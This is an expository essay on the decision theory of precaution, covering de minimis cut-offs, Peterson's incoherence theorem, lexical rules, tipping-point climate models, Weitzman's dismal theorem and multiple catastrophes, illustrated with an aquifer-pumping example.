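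The table applies each proposal to the farmers' request for five more metres.

| Reason for giving one danger more weight | Ordinary year | Severe drought |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on one side | Favours refusal | No help, because there is evidence on both sides |
| Ruin that spreads (Taleb and colleagues) | No help, because the damage is local | No help unless only one danger could spread |
| History of late warnings | Favours taking the salt seriously | Warns against neglecting the salt, but does not show which danger is greater |
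| Causing harm is worse than withholding a benefit | Favours refusal | Both sides can use it |
| Imposing risk without consent | Favours refusal if others depend on the aquifer | Both sides can use it, but it favours refusal if the town supports the farmers and workers |

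## Small steps, cut-offs and the consistency of precautionary rules

The usual way to keep a precautionary rule from forbidding almost everything is a de minimis cut-off, which Sandin and colleagues suggested. If the board sets the cut-off at 1 in 1,000, it can ignore any less likely threat and approve a fence without a long inquiry into whether the posts might crack the clay. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, cite a definition by the philosopher Martin Peterson under which only the probability matters, however severe the threat.

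It can be hard to tell whether a threat falls below the cut-off. Suppose a farmer asks to lower the water table by 10 centimetres from 40 metres. The hazard is 1 in 600 under the uniform prior, but 1 in 1,600 if the board gives even odds that there is no threshold, so the board may ignore the danger under one prior but not the other.

Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, ask how a regulator should combine an estimate of a risk with doubts about that estimate. Multiplying the estimated risk by the regulator's confidence in it would be perverse, because the risk would look smaller the less the regulator trusted the estimate. It makes more sense to ask how large the risk would be if the estimate were wrong. Suppose the board is 90% sure that a sea barrier has a one-in-a-billion chance of cracking the clay, and thinks the chance is 1 in 50 if that estimate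 is wrong. The overall chance is then about 1 in 500, which is above the cut-off. But the board may have no good reason to choose 1 in 50 over 1 in 5,000.

### Five thousand permitted steps

When a threshold's location is unknown, the cut-off fails to limit total risk even if everyone accepts the uniform prior. With the water table at 40 metres, the threshold is equally likely to lie in any of the next 6,000 centimetres. Lowering the water table by 1 centimetre therefore has a hazard of 1 in 6,000, and the board allows it. The hazard of each further centimetre is slightly higher, but it doesn't reach 1 in 1,000 until the water table is at 90 metres. By then, unless salt has come in, the board will have approved 5,000 steps without breaking its rule. The chance that the threshold lies in those 50 metres is 50/60, so the total risk is 83%.

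The depth at which the rule stops the pumping depends on the size of the steps.

| Size of each step | Hazard of the first step from 40 metres | Depth at which the rule stops pumping | Total risk from 40 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 centimetres | 1 in 600 | 40 metres | none |
| 5 centimetres | 1 in 1,200 | 50 metres | 17% |
| 2 centimetres | 1 in 3,000 | 80 metres | 67% |
| 1 centimetre | 1 in 6,000 | 90 metres | 83% |
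| 1 millimetre | 1 in 60,000 | 99 metres | 98% |

Farmers who ask for less at a time can therefore go deeper. Under the other three priors, the hazard of a 1-centimetre step never reaches 1 in 1,000, so the rule never stops them. A stricter cut-off only makes them take smaller steps. If the board ignored only hazards below one in a million, farmers could still reach 90 metres in steps of a hundredth of a millimetre.

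Nobody would apply to pump a single centimetre deeper, but 5,000 households might each want a small well. Ignoring risks below a cut-off works tolerably for an isolated danger, such as one fence, but fails when many small risks add up to a large one, as they do on the way to a threshold.

The same thing can happen when a risk is divided among people. Lundgren and Stefánsson warn that a cut-off may lead a regulator to ignore the certain death of a person. For example, if a chemical will kill exactly one of a million people and nobody knows which, each of them faces a risk of one in a million. A regulator who considers each person's risk separately might ignore them all.

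### Where a plan ends

If the board judged whole plans instead of steps, it would refuse a plan to go from 40 to 90 metres, because its 83% risk is far above the cut-off. The largest plan it could ignore would lower the water table by 6 centimetres. But if the farmers completed that plan safely, they could propose another of just under 6 centimetres, and after about 1,800 such plans they would be at 90 metres.

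To prevent this, the board has to decide which steps belong together. If the farmers decide, they can divide a large project into small ones. If the board treats each year as a separate plan, its running total of the risk resets to zero every January. A second district that draws on the same aquifer may have its own board, which counts only that district's wells.

Suppose the board instead limits the total risk taken over all time. If it counts risks that the farmers have already survived, it may treat two districts with the same water table and the same prospects differently because one took more risk in the past. If it ignores those risks, the farmers get a fresh allowance whenever they survive a plan.

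Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, argue that regulators must apply a cut-off either locally or globally, and that both cause problems. They were answering Aven and Seif, who defend the cut-off as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". The cut-off can be useful if a regulator knows which risks belong together.

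For the aquifer, a fixed limit on depth would work better, because nobody can evade it by taking smaller steps. But under the uniform prior, the cut-off of 1 in 1,000 would put that limit at 40.06 metres. A 45-metre limit would carry a risk of 8.3%, which is too high to call negligible. The board could defend it only by arguing that the extra crops are worth the risk.

### Two ways to leave room for trade-offs

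Many defenders of precaution accept such trade-offs, since otherwise the slightest increase in catastrophic risk would outweigh any benefit. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, gives the example of AI research. Most people support it for benefits such as safer roads and better medical diagnoses, even if they know scholars have warned of catastrophe.

Stefánsson argues that a precautionary rule can allow trade-offs only if it either treats small differences in catastrophic risk between options as irrelevant or permits any catastrophic risk below a certain level. Each of these provisos conflicts with a plausible requirement for good decisions.

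If the board overlooks small differences in risk, its preferences can form a cycle. Suppose it overlooks differences of less than one percentage point and compares plans to pump from 40 metres to 45, 45.5 or 46. Under the uniform prior, their risks are 8.3%, 9.2% and 10%. The board prefers 45.5 metres to 45 because it overlooks the difference in risk and the harvest is larger, and it prefers 46 to 45.5 for the same reason. But the risk at 46 metres is 1.7 points higher than at 45, so the board prefers 45 to 46.

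This violates transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should also prefer X to Z. A common argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. If the board would pay a small fee each time it switched to a plan it prefers, it could end up back at its original plan with less money. A few philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, doubt that preferences must be transitive, but most decision theorists insist on it.

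Accepting risks below a fixed level avoids the circle but makes it unsafe to judge decisions separately. Suppose the board accepts any risk up to 5%, and farmers apply to use two pesticides, each with an independent 3% chance of poisoning the aquifer. The board would approve each pesticide if it judged them separately, but it would have to reject the pair, because together they have a 5.9% chance of poisoning the aquifer.

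The board violates a requirement that Stefánsson calls Sub-alternative Dominance. If one option is at least as good as another in every part, it should be at least as good as a whole. The requirement applies only when the parts don't affect one another. Someone can reasonably enjoy a few drinks on any given evening and still prefer never drinking to drinking every evening, because the harm of one evening depends on the others. The pesticides don't interact in this way, yet the board judges the pair differently from each one alone.

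Stefánsson grants that this may not be strictly an inconsistency, but it is a practical problem. A regulator could not safely judge each chemical when a farmer applied to use it, and would instead have to consider together every chemical that anyone might ever want to use. Overlooking small differences causes this problem as well as the circle. A fixed level, however, is rigid in a way that overlooking small differences is not, because once a risk is exactly at the level, no benefit can justify increasing it.

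### Peterson's theorem

The circular preferences are closely related to a result in Martin Peterson's 2006 paper *The Precautionary Principle is Incoherent*. Four years earlier, Peterson had co-written a defence of the principle with Sandin and colleagues. He argues that a precautionary rule conflicts with other requirements on good decisions, whereas Sunstein objects that the principle forbids every option.

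One of Peterson's two theorems concerns a rule that ranks acts only by how likely they are to cause a catastrophe, and treats acts with the same likelihood as equally good. This conflicts with the principle that, other things being equal, it is better for a worse outcome to be less likely. Suppose two plans each have a 5% chance of catastrophe, but one is more likely to spoil every well and the other is more likely to spoil half of them. The rule ranks them equally, though the second is clearly better. This is only a small problem for defenders of precaution, because they can stop treating such plans as equally good.

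The more important theorem uses a weaker rule. Let L(X) be the likelihood that act X causes a catastrophe, and let L(Y) ≫ L(X) mean that Y is "sufficiently" more likely than X to cause one. Peterson doesn't define "sufficiently", and the likelihoods need only be comparable, not precise. X ≻ Y means that X is better than Y, X ~ Y that they are equally good, and X ≽ Y that X is at least as good. The theorem shows that no decision rule can satisfy all four conditions below.

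| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | If two acts could cause equally bad catastrophes, neither negligibly unlikely, and Y is sufficiently more likely to do so, then X is better | If L(Y) ≫ L(X), then X ≻ Y |
| Trade-offs (the Archimedean condition) | If the odds among ordinary outcomes get worse, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of catastrophe exactly makes up for it | For some Y with worse ordinary odds and L(Y) < L(X), Y ~ X |
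| Dominance | If X turns out at least as well as Y in every possible state of the world, s, then Y is not better | If X(s) ≽ Y(s) for every s, then not Y ≻ X |
| Ordering | The decision-maker can rank any two acts, and the rankings are transitive | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X; if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |

Boyer-Kassem (2017) illustrates the trade-off condition in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* with a gamble that has a 25% chance each of gaining 10, gaining 5, losing 5 and losing 10. If the chance of gaining 10 falls to 15% and the chance of gaining 5 rises to 35%, the gamble gets worse. Moving ten percentage points from losing 10 to losing 5 exactly makes up for this.

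Steel objects that exact compensation makes no sense when people can only sort outcomes into rough classes such as "good", "poor" and "catastrophic". Stefánsson responds with a weaker condition, which requires only that the benefits at least make up for the extra risk. The proof then works like the circle of pumping plans. It starts with a plan X₀ and raises the risk of catastrophe slightly, adding enough benefit that the new plan, X₁, is at least as good. This step is repeated until the risk is sufficiently higher than in X₀. By transitivity, the last plan is at least as good as X₀, but by the precaution condition it is worse. This version doesn't need dominance or a complete ranking, but it does assume that the increases in risk can eventually add up to a sufficient one.

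Peterson keeps trade-offs and transitivity but gives up precaution as a rule for choosing acts. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, he would keep precaution as a rule about what to believe when the science is uncertain.

### Boyer-Kassem's reply

Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic of the theorem but rejects its premises. One objection is that the theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, whereas precaution is often meant for cases of ignorance. For example, the people who approved the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had not listed that danger. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replies that the likelihoods must be comparable in principle, but that the decision-maker need not know how they compare. Boyer-Kassem accepts this about likelihoods but maintains that some outcomes may be impossible to compare in value.

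Boyer-Kassem also argues that Peterson's precaution condition misrepresents the principle because it depends only on the most likely way each act could end in catastrophe. In his example, a team has to repair a leaking nuclear plant by one of two methods. Suppose one method kills the team in a single scenario with a probability of 10%, and the other kills it in eight scenarios with a probability of 3% each. The second method is more than twice as dangerous, yet the condition favours it because 3% is lower than 10%.

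Peterson replied that it is better to merge scenarios with the same outcome, which gives the right answer of 24% against 10%. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, answered that the scenarios may really differ, and that Peterson had not explained which ones to merge. Stefánsson later defended merging, because decision theorists usually distinguish scenarios only by their outcomes, but accepted that the condition should apply only where a single catastrophe is at stake. Boyer-Kassem's criticism is therefore fair if the condition is meant as a general rule. It matters less to the theorem, since the pumping plans all risk the same single catastrophe and still produce the circle.

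Boyer-Kassem's most important objection is to the trade-off condition. He argues that the point of precaution is that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even if this means giving up enormous benefits. Anyone who believes this already rejects the trade-off condition, so the two can be expected to conflict. He takes the theorem to show where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis, and he holds that whether to accept trade-offs depends on how people value different outcomes, not on whether they are rational.

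He is right that the theorem does not count against anyone who refuses all such trade-offs. But many defenders of precaution accept some of these trade-offs to avoid the charge of absolutism, and the theorem is a serious problem for them.

### Without precise probabilities or complete preferences

Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, asks whether the conflict remains when some likelihoods and some values cannot be compared. Stewart allows a set of probability functions, and treats one event as at least as likely as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high a probability. The board could use its four priors as such a set.

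Stewart also replaces the ranking of acts with a choice function, C, which picks the acceptable options from any menu. If C({X, Y}) = {X}, only X is acceptable. If C({X, Y}) = {X, Y}, the board may choose either, but it need not think them equally good, because it may be unable to compare a harvest with a risk to the aquifer.

Two conditions are now enough for a contradiction:

- **Precaution:** if Y is sufficiently more likely than X to cause a comparable catastrophe, and neither risk is negligible, then C({X, Y}) = {X}.
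- **Trade-offs:** for at least one such pair of acts, Y belongs to C({X, Y}).

The conflict therefore does not depend on precise probabilities, complete preferences or even transitivity, so appealing to values that cannot be compared does not remove it. The proof is very short because one condition rules out Y in every such pair and the other allows Y in at least one. This supports Boyer-Kassem's view that precaution and trade-offs conflict directly.

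Stewart's trade-off condition is weaker than earlier ones because it concerns only one pair of acts, but it is more demanding than Stefánsson's in that the extra risk must be large enough to count as sufficient. A board that accepts only smaller increases in risk can reject Stewart's condition and keep Stefánsson's, but it must then give up transitivity.

Stewart suggests applying the two kinds of reasoning in turn. The board first keeps every option that has the best expected outcome under at least one prior, and then chooses the most cautious of these. If losing the aquifer would cost 50 million euros and pumping five more metres would bring in 3 million, pumping is best under some priors and stopping under others, so the board stops, which is the more cautious option. If the water were worth 5 million, pumping would be best under every prior, so the board would pump. This approach drops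 the requirement that a large enough difference in catastrophic risk always decides the choice.

### Refusing to trade

In correspondence with Stefánsson, Steel took the theorems to show which parts of standard decision theory a defender of precaution must reject. He and Paul Bartha have since defended a lexical rule that Bartha had developed with C. T. DesRoches. The rule ranks options first by their probability of catastrophe, and by ordinary costs and benefits only if those probabilities are equal. It is transitive and allows no trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary goods.

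Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that the lexical rule gives far too much weight to tiny differences in risk. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The physicists were almost certainly right that it was safe, but they could not justifiably be 100% sure. The rule would have required them to abandon the experiment if doing so reduced that risk at all, whatever they hoped to learn. If holding the water table at 40 metres were completely safe, the rule would likewise forbid lowering it by a millimetre, even to save the whole harvest.

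A de minimis cut-off would permit the experiment, but a tiny increase in risk that crosses the cut-off could then change whether an action is permitted. Making the cut-off vague brings back the problem of small steps. Stefánsson imagines God offering a government a series of deals, each with more economic growth and a slightly higher chance of human extinction than the one before. If no single increase is big enough to matter, the government prefers each deal to the last, until it reaches one that is plainly worse than the first. It can avoid this cycle of preferences by refusing to choose whenever the vague cut-off leaves the answer unclear, but that would paralyse it.

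Some applications of the rule also need a cut-off for what counts as a catastrophe. If the board counted the loss of 50 wells as a catastrophe but not the loss of 49, the fiftieth well would matter more than any harvest. Stefánsson accepts that a climatic tipping point may be different, because a system either crosses it or does not. This distinction helps with the aquifer if salt would spoil every well, but not if it might spoil only some.

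Bartha and DesRoches defend the lexical rule mainly as a faithful model of how people reason about precaution in actual cases. They and Steel also argue that when nobody can establish the probabilities, a simple rule like this one may lead to better decisions than an elaborate calculation with invented numbers, and Stefánsson agrees that it sometimes may. In an ordinary year, the board could use the lexical rule to refuse deeper pumping without settling on a prior, because 45 metres is more dangerous than 40 under every prior. In the drought, if the ruin of the farms also counts as a catastrophe, the rule selects whichever option has the lower probability of catastrophe. The board would then need to know which probability is lower, and its four priors might give different answers.

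## Expected loss with one unknown threshold and with several catastrophes

A board that follows the lexical rule looks only at which option is less likely to end in catastrophe, even if one catastrophe would be far worse than the other. Expected loss also accounts for severity. With a single threshold, the basic rule is to take a step if its gain exceeds the hazard multiplied by the loss from crossing. If refusing the step is also dangerous, the board can count the reduction in that danger as part of the gain.

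Suppose that in the drought, salt would cost the district 50 million euros and the ruin of the farms would cost 30 million. If the water table stays at 40 metres, the farms have a 20% chance of ruin, and pumping five more metres would reduce this to 5%. The extra water is worth 15% of 30 million euros, or 4.5 million. The expected loss from salt is 4.2 million under the uniform prior and less under the other three, so the board should let the farmers pump under any of the four priors. If the farms' chance of ruin without the extra water were only 15%, the gain would be 3 million euros, and the decision would again depend on the prior.

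The board can now choose between two opposed dangers, because their expected losses are rarely exactly equal. But it has to estimate the probability of each catastrophe and the loss it would cause, and it may have little evidence for either estimate.

The basic rule can also fail because it is applied to one step at a time. Suppose every 5 metres would bring in 2.5 million euros. Under the long-tailed prior, the step from 40 to 45 metres has an expected loss of 2.6 million, so it is not worth taking by itself. But each safe step makes the next one less dangerous. A plan to continue to 100 metres, stopping if salt appears, has an expected gain of 23.5 million euros and an expected loss of 20 million, so the first step is worth taking as the start of that plan. Under the uniform prior, each step is more dangerous than the one before, so later steps cannot justify a step that isn't worth taking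 by itself.

### Value before and after the threshold

Lemoine and Traeger deal with later steps by using value functions. A value function gives the total benefit, now and in the future, that a planner can expect from a given starting point by making the best choices from then on. They use one value function for the world before the threshold, V₀, and another for the world after it, V₁. Leaving out random variation in the weather, the two are

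V₁(S) = max { u + βV₁(S′) }

V₀(S) = max { u + β[(1 − h)V₀(S′) + hV₁(S′)] }.

Here S is the present state of the economy and climate, S′ is next year's state, u is this year's benefit, and β is the weight the planner gives to next year compared with this one. "Max" means the planner makes the best available choice. Next year the planner will be in the world after the threshold with probability h, the hazard, and in the world before it with probability 1 − h.

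Lemoine and Traeger solve the first equation and put the result into the second, so they calculate the loss from crossing the threshold, V₀ − V₁, instead of assuming it. The loss depends on how well people can cope afterwards. If the district's farmers could switch to crops that tolerate brackish water, V₁ would be higher, the loss would be smaller, and a planner would accept a greater hazard.

The threshold affects today's choice because one more unit of emissions can make a crossing more likely and can change how much harm a crossing would do. The second effect sometimes encourages risk-taking. In October 2011, for example, eurozone leaders agreed to write off part of Greece's debt. Lemoine and Traeger point out that other indebted countries expecting similar treatment would have less reason to avoid a debt crisis, because they would have to repay only part of any further borrowing.

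For their climate calculations, they add an unknown temperature threshold to DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's widely used model of the world economy and climate. They consider two kinds of tipping point, one at a time. The first strengthens the feedbacks that amplify warming, so that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by 4, 5 or 6°C instead of 3°C. The second weakens the forests, soils and oceans that absorb carbon dioxide, so that it leaves the atmosphere 25%, 50% or 75% more slowly.

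The planner chooses a carbon tax equal to the future harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The table gives results for the strongest version of each tipping point, assuming the world never crosses the threshold.

| Possible tipping point | Best tax in 2015, per tonne | Peak warming | Peak carbon dioxide, parts per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about $10 | 3.3°C | 637 |
| Stronger feedbacks | $13.5 | 2.8°C | 560 |
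| Weaker carbon absorption | $14 | 3.0°C | 588 |

The possibility of tipping raises the tax by up to about 40%, but the best policy is still far from what most defenders of precaution would want. Under the uniform prior that Lemoine and Traeger use, the threshold has an almost 60% chance of lying below 2.8°C, and their planner accepts that risk. If she ignored the danger, the chance of crossing the threshold would be about 73%. She accepts so much risk partly because crossing damages the economy without ruining it, and she can respond to stronger feedbacks by cutting emissions sharply.

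The prior matters about as much as the kind of tipping point. When Lemoine and Traeger lower the highest possible threshold from 4.27°C to 3°C, the 2015 tax rises to as much as $16.5, and warming peaks just above 2.5°C. As they raise it towards 9°C, the best policy approaches what it would be without a tipping point. Greater uncertainty about the threshold's location makes this planner less cautious, because a wider uniform prior puts more probability on temperatures the world will never reach. It makes less difference if the planner also dislikes poorly known probabilities, which adds under $2 to the 2015 tax.

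### How the tax should change over time

In the published version of *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) conclude that the danger of tipping raises the best tax by more as time passes. Lontzek and colleagues (2015) found the opposite, with a tax that starts considerably higher and then grows more slowly.

Gerlagh and Liski (2018), in *Carbon prices for the next hundred years*, show that both patterns can arise, depending on what people have learned from past warming. In an ordinary climate model, the carbon price rises roughly in line with the economy, because a richer world has more to lose from each degree of warming. If everyone already believed that the first degree of warming was safe, they would learn nothing about higher temperatures by getting through it without a disaster, and the price should grow faster than the economy as the world approached the dangerous range. But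 if a disaster could already have happened and has not, people have some reason to think it less likely than they feared. The price should then grow more slowly than the economy and may even fall.

Lemoine and Traeger's uniform prior resembles the case of the clay with exactly one crack. Gerlagh and Liski's planner is uncertain whether a disaster will ever come, so she is more like the farmers who don't know how good their clay is.

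Gerlagh and Liski estimate that the two influences on the price roughly balance, so that it grows at about the same rate as the economy for the next hundred years. This assumes a possible disaster that would cost about 10% of world output at 3°C of warming. They also find that the unknown disaster would have to be about ten times as large as the central estimates in the literature to justify ending carbon emissions by 2100, a goal they attribute to the 2015 UN climate conference. Someone who thinks this goal is obviously right could take the result as a reason to doubt those estimates.

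The best policy also depends on how quickly emissions affect the temperature. If the effect were immediate, the best policy in Lemoine and Traeger's model would hold the temperature for most of a century at the highest level known to be safe, because going higher would risk tipping again and staying slightly lower would bring little benefit. But the temperature responds slowly to emissions, and when they include this delay the long plateau disappears. Wiskich (2019), in *The Optimal Carbon Tax with a Tipping Climate and Peak Temperature*, does find a prolonged peak, with emissions rebounding before and during it and the tax falling as a share of output.

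These disagreements make it unwise to add a standard surcharge to the carbon price for tipping risk. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes an exercise in which readers add an irreversible tipping point to a climate model. The expected result is a higher carbon price and earlier emission cuts, especially if the threshold is low. But the size of the increase depends on the assumed hazard, and the text warns against treating it as a "universal numerical multiplier".

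### Finding the threshold as fast as possible

Expected-loss calculations can also favour moving towards a threshold quickly. In the reserve problem that Décamps and colleagues analyse, the manager wants to maximise the total she takes from the reserve, with earlier withdrawals counting for more. She can still draw on the reserve after the system tips, but on worse terms, so she wants it to tip as late as possible.

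Suppose the reserve holds 80 units of water. The manager wants to draw it down to 40 if the system has not tipped, but only to 60 if it has, because the damaged system needs a larger reserve. She can safely take the first 20 units at once, since she would want to take them in either case. If she also took the next 20 at once and the threshold was at 50, she would end up with 40 units in a system where she wanted 60. If she took them gradually, she could stop at 50. But going slowly delays the benefit of taking the water if the threshold is below 40.

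The manager's solution is to draw down the reserve very fast while watching for the threshold, and to stop as soon as she finds it. Doubling the speed always improves the result, but drawing the reserve down in a single instant is worse because she could no longer stop in time. No policy therefore achieves the best possible result, but Décamps and colleagues show that she can get as close to it as she likes by finding the threshold "as fast as possible".

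This result arises only when the manager would want a larger reserve after tipping than her target before tipping. If she would want a smaller one, she can draw the reserve down to her target in one go, because she wouldn't regret doing so even if she crossed the threshold on the way. The model also assumes that she notices the tipping point immediately and that the damaged system still has value. In the aquifer, salt might take years to reach the wells, so a district that pumped fast and planned to stop at the first taste of salt could go far past the threshold before it knew.

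### When the damage comes late

Such delays make a safe record weaker evidence of safety and also change what the district should do. Liski and Salanié show that the legacy, the probability that the threshold has already been crossed, can justify either more caution or less, depending on whether pulling back would reduce the damage from a catastrophe already on its way.

Consider first a case in which pulling back would do little good. A planner who has not yet stopped compares the lasting gain from one more metre with

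a/(a + r) × [(1 − π)λD + πD′],

and she stops when the gain no longer exceeds this cost. The legacy is π. The hazard per metre, given that no crossing has happened, is λ, and D is the damage from a catastrophe. D′ is the extra damage that one more metre would do if the salt were already coming. The fraction in front reduces the cost because the damage comes later. In it, r is the discount rate, the annual rate at which the planner reduces the weight of future losses, and a is the chance per year that a catastrophe already under way arrives.

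At 40 metres under the uniform prior, λ is 1/60. With damage of 50 million euros and no delay, the next metre has an expected cost of 833,000 euros. If salt takes ten years on average to arrive and the discount rate is 3%, the cost falls to about 640,000 euros. If there is also a 20% chance that the district has already crossed the threshold, and one more metre would do no further harm if it had, the cost falls to about 510,000 euros. If the extra metre is worth 600,000 euros, the district should refuse it when certain that it has not crossed the threshold, but accept it when there is a 20% chance that it has. The farmers have more reason to use the water while they can if the aquifer may be lost anyway, an effect Liski and Salanié call fatalism.

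If pulling back would greatly reduce the damage, a larger legacy calls for more caution. Liski and Salanié give the example of a pandemic in which too many infections might make hospitals collapse. A planner who puts a high value on saving lives may impose a strict lockdown early on, because a collapse may already be coming and fewer infections would make it less deadly. As time passes without a collapse, she becomes more confident that earlier infections did not trigger one. She then relaxes the lockdown and lets infections rise, possibly above their level when the lockdown began. In the district, the equivalent would be to let the water table recover now and perhaps pump deeper in twenty years.

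Similar reasoning applies to a limit on the total carbon dioxide that people can ever emit without causing a catastrophe. If emission cuts would do little to lessen a catastrophe already under way, Liski and Salanié find that a larger legacy justifies higher total emissions. If cuts would help, a large enough legacy justifies sharp reductions at first, with some emissions postponed. Two countries with the same preferences and the same total emissions could therefore need different policies if one had emitted faster.

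Guillouet and Martimort reach a similar conclusion from a model in which crossing the threshold permanently raises the yearly chance of catastrophe. After crossing it, the decision-maker can no longer affect that chance, so she has no reason to hold back. The more strongly she suspects that she has crossed it, the closer she comes to acting as she would if she ignored the danger.

They also use the model to explain why societies might adopt a precautionary principle. They imagine a series of decision-makers, each briefly in charge, who base their choices only on total past activity. If later decision-makers cannot detect that an earlier one did more than expected, they remain too confident that the threshold is still ahead and that they can postpone crossing it. All of them then act more cautiously than the best policy requires. This explains precaution but does not fully justify it, since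 people who knew the whole history could do better.

### When expected loss has no limit

The calculations so far use a finite loss for each catastrophe. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argues that a proper calculation may give an infinite expected loss, a result known as the dismal theorem.

The total expected loss from a series of disasters can be finite or unlimited, depending on how fast their costs rise as their probabilities fall. Suppose the first disaster has a probability of 1% and would cost 100 billion euros, so its expected loss is 1 billion. If each further disaster is ten times less likely than the one before but five times as costly, the expected losses are 1 billion, 0.5 billion, 0.25 billion and so on, and they never add up to more than 2 billion. If each is instead twenty times as costly as the one before, the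 expected losses are 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and so on, so the less likely disasters contribute more and the total has no limit.

A probability distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. Weitzman argues that limited experience produces fat tails. Suppose economic growth follows a bell curve, and people know its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A result five standard deviations below the average then has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. If people have to estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations, they must allow for the possibility that it is larger than their estimate. This gives a fat-tailed distribution called Student's t. With ten degrees of freedom, which corresponds to a small sample, a result that far below the average has a probability of about 1 in 3,700.

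Weitzman then asks how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit in the future. In his main model, an extra unit is worth C^(−η) to someone with consumption C, so it is worth more to people who have less, and a larger η makes the difference greater. If η is 2, a unit is worth 100 times as much to people with a tenth of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people with a hundredth. Under Student's t, the probabilities of such collapses fall too slowly to offset these rising values, so the average value of the guaranteed unit is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but the average remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

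Taken literally, this means people should give up almost everything today for one guaranteed unit later. Weitzman does not recommend that, and he limits the loss by putting a finite but very large value on the survival of civilisation or the natural world, much as governments put a finite value on preventing a death. The results of a cost-benefit analysis then depend heavily on the chosen value, which can matter more than the discount rate.

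To show why this might matter in practice, Weitzman offers rough probabilities of 5% for eventual warming of more than 10°C and 1% for more than 20°C. He drew on 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and added an allowance for greenhouse gases released by thawing soils and similar processes. He calls the figures "wildly uncertain" and says they are not based on hard science. He argues that this vagueness is no reason to ignore the worst outcomes, because it fattens the tail of the probability distribution.

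Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that the choice of distribution is important but argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he develops the argument by showing that a fat tail alone doesn't make the expected loss infinite. Suppose the probability of very low consumption, c, is proportional to c^k, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected loss is then finite whenever k + 2 is greater than η. It is finite if k is 1.5 and η is 2.5, but infinite if k is 1 and η is 3.5. This shows how much Weitzman's result depends on the distribution he chose, though it doesn't refute his mathematics, because his distribution has an even fatter tail than these.

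Nordhaus also objects to treating zero consumption as infinitely bad. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit the Earth, and deflecting it would cost 10 trillion dollars. On Weitzman's assumptions, the world should pay even if the probability of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thinks it is more realistic to treat such an outcome as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Weitzman's own solution does much the same, so they disagree mainly about how much the worst outcomes should count.

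Nordhaus looks at past collapses in consumption and finds that their distribution does not seem to have a tail fat enough for the dismal theorem to apply. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but weaker evidence about a climate threshold that no modern economy has crossed, because the record contains no data on what happens beyond it.

Nordhaus's most useful point for policy is that the theorem does not compare policies. An infinite expected loss from climate change would not show that a particular measure was worth taking. If nothing could stop the very largest asteroids, for example, the harm they might do would be no reason to choose one defence over another. If every available policy leaves some chance of total collapse, they could all have an infinite expected loss. The board could not then use expected loss to rank them, just as Pascal could not use expected value to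 choose among many gods. The choice depends on how much each policy reduces the danger, and that reduction can be finite even when the total expected loss is infinite.

Nordhaus suggests a test that doesn't require settling the mathematics. Regulators deciding how far to keep buildings from an earthquake fault could start with earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then include rarer and rarer ones. If the best distance settles at around 200 metres, they can safely stop there. If it keeps growing, they cannot use expected loss to choose a distance. The district's salt problem would pass this test as long as the loss could not exceed the aquifer's value of 50 million euros.

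### Two catastrophes that are each worth averting

Even when losses are finite and probabilities are known, judging catastrophes separately can lead to the wrong decision. Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) shows this with an example in which two catastrophes will certainly happen at a future date unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption, so both would cut it to a quarter. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption today and 35% at the later date.

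Consumption starts at 1, and welfare is −(1/consumption today + 1/future consumption). Extra consumption adds more welfare when people have less. Welfare is always negative, and values closer to zero are better. A society that averts both catastrophes gives up 35% of its consumption to avert the first, then 35% of what remains to avert the second.

| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Future consumption | Welfare |
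|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Each precaution passes an ordinary cost-benefit test when considered separately. Society would be willing to pay up to 40% of its consumption to avert either catastrophe while the other remained, and doing so would cost 35%. Yet society does best by averting only one.

Paying for the first precaution makes society poorer today, so a further sacrifice hurts more. Society also has less to fear from the second catastrophe, because the first will no longer make things worse. Averting both is worth 60% of consumption, not 80%. Once society has averted one, averting the other is worth only a third of the remaining consumption, which is less than the 35% it costs.

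The second catastrophe also makes averting the first more valuable. Society would pay at most 33% to avert the first if it were the only threat, but the second raises that limit to 40%, because a further loss hurts people more if they are already poor. An analyst who studied one threat in isolation could therefore recommend too little precaution, although adding up separate recommendations for several threats could result in too much.

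Martin and Pindyck show that averting the worst catastrophe first and then deciding about the others can also fail. Suppose one catastrophe would cut consumption by 75% and costs 62% to avert, while each of two smaller ones would halve consumption and costs 32% to avert. The formula from the two-catastrophe example gives these results.

| Catastrophes averted | Welfare |
|---|---|
| None | −17.00 |
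| One smaller | −13.24 |
| The largest | −13.16 |
| The largest and one smaller | −11.61 |
| All three | −11.38 |
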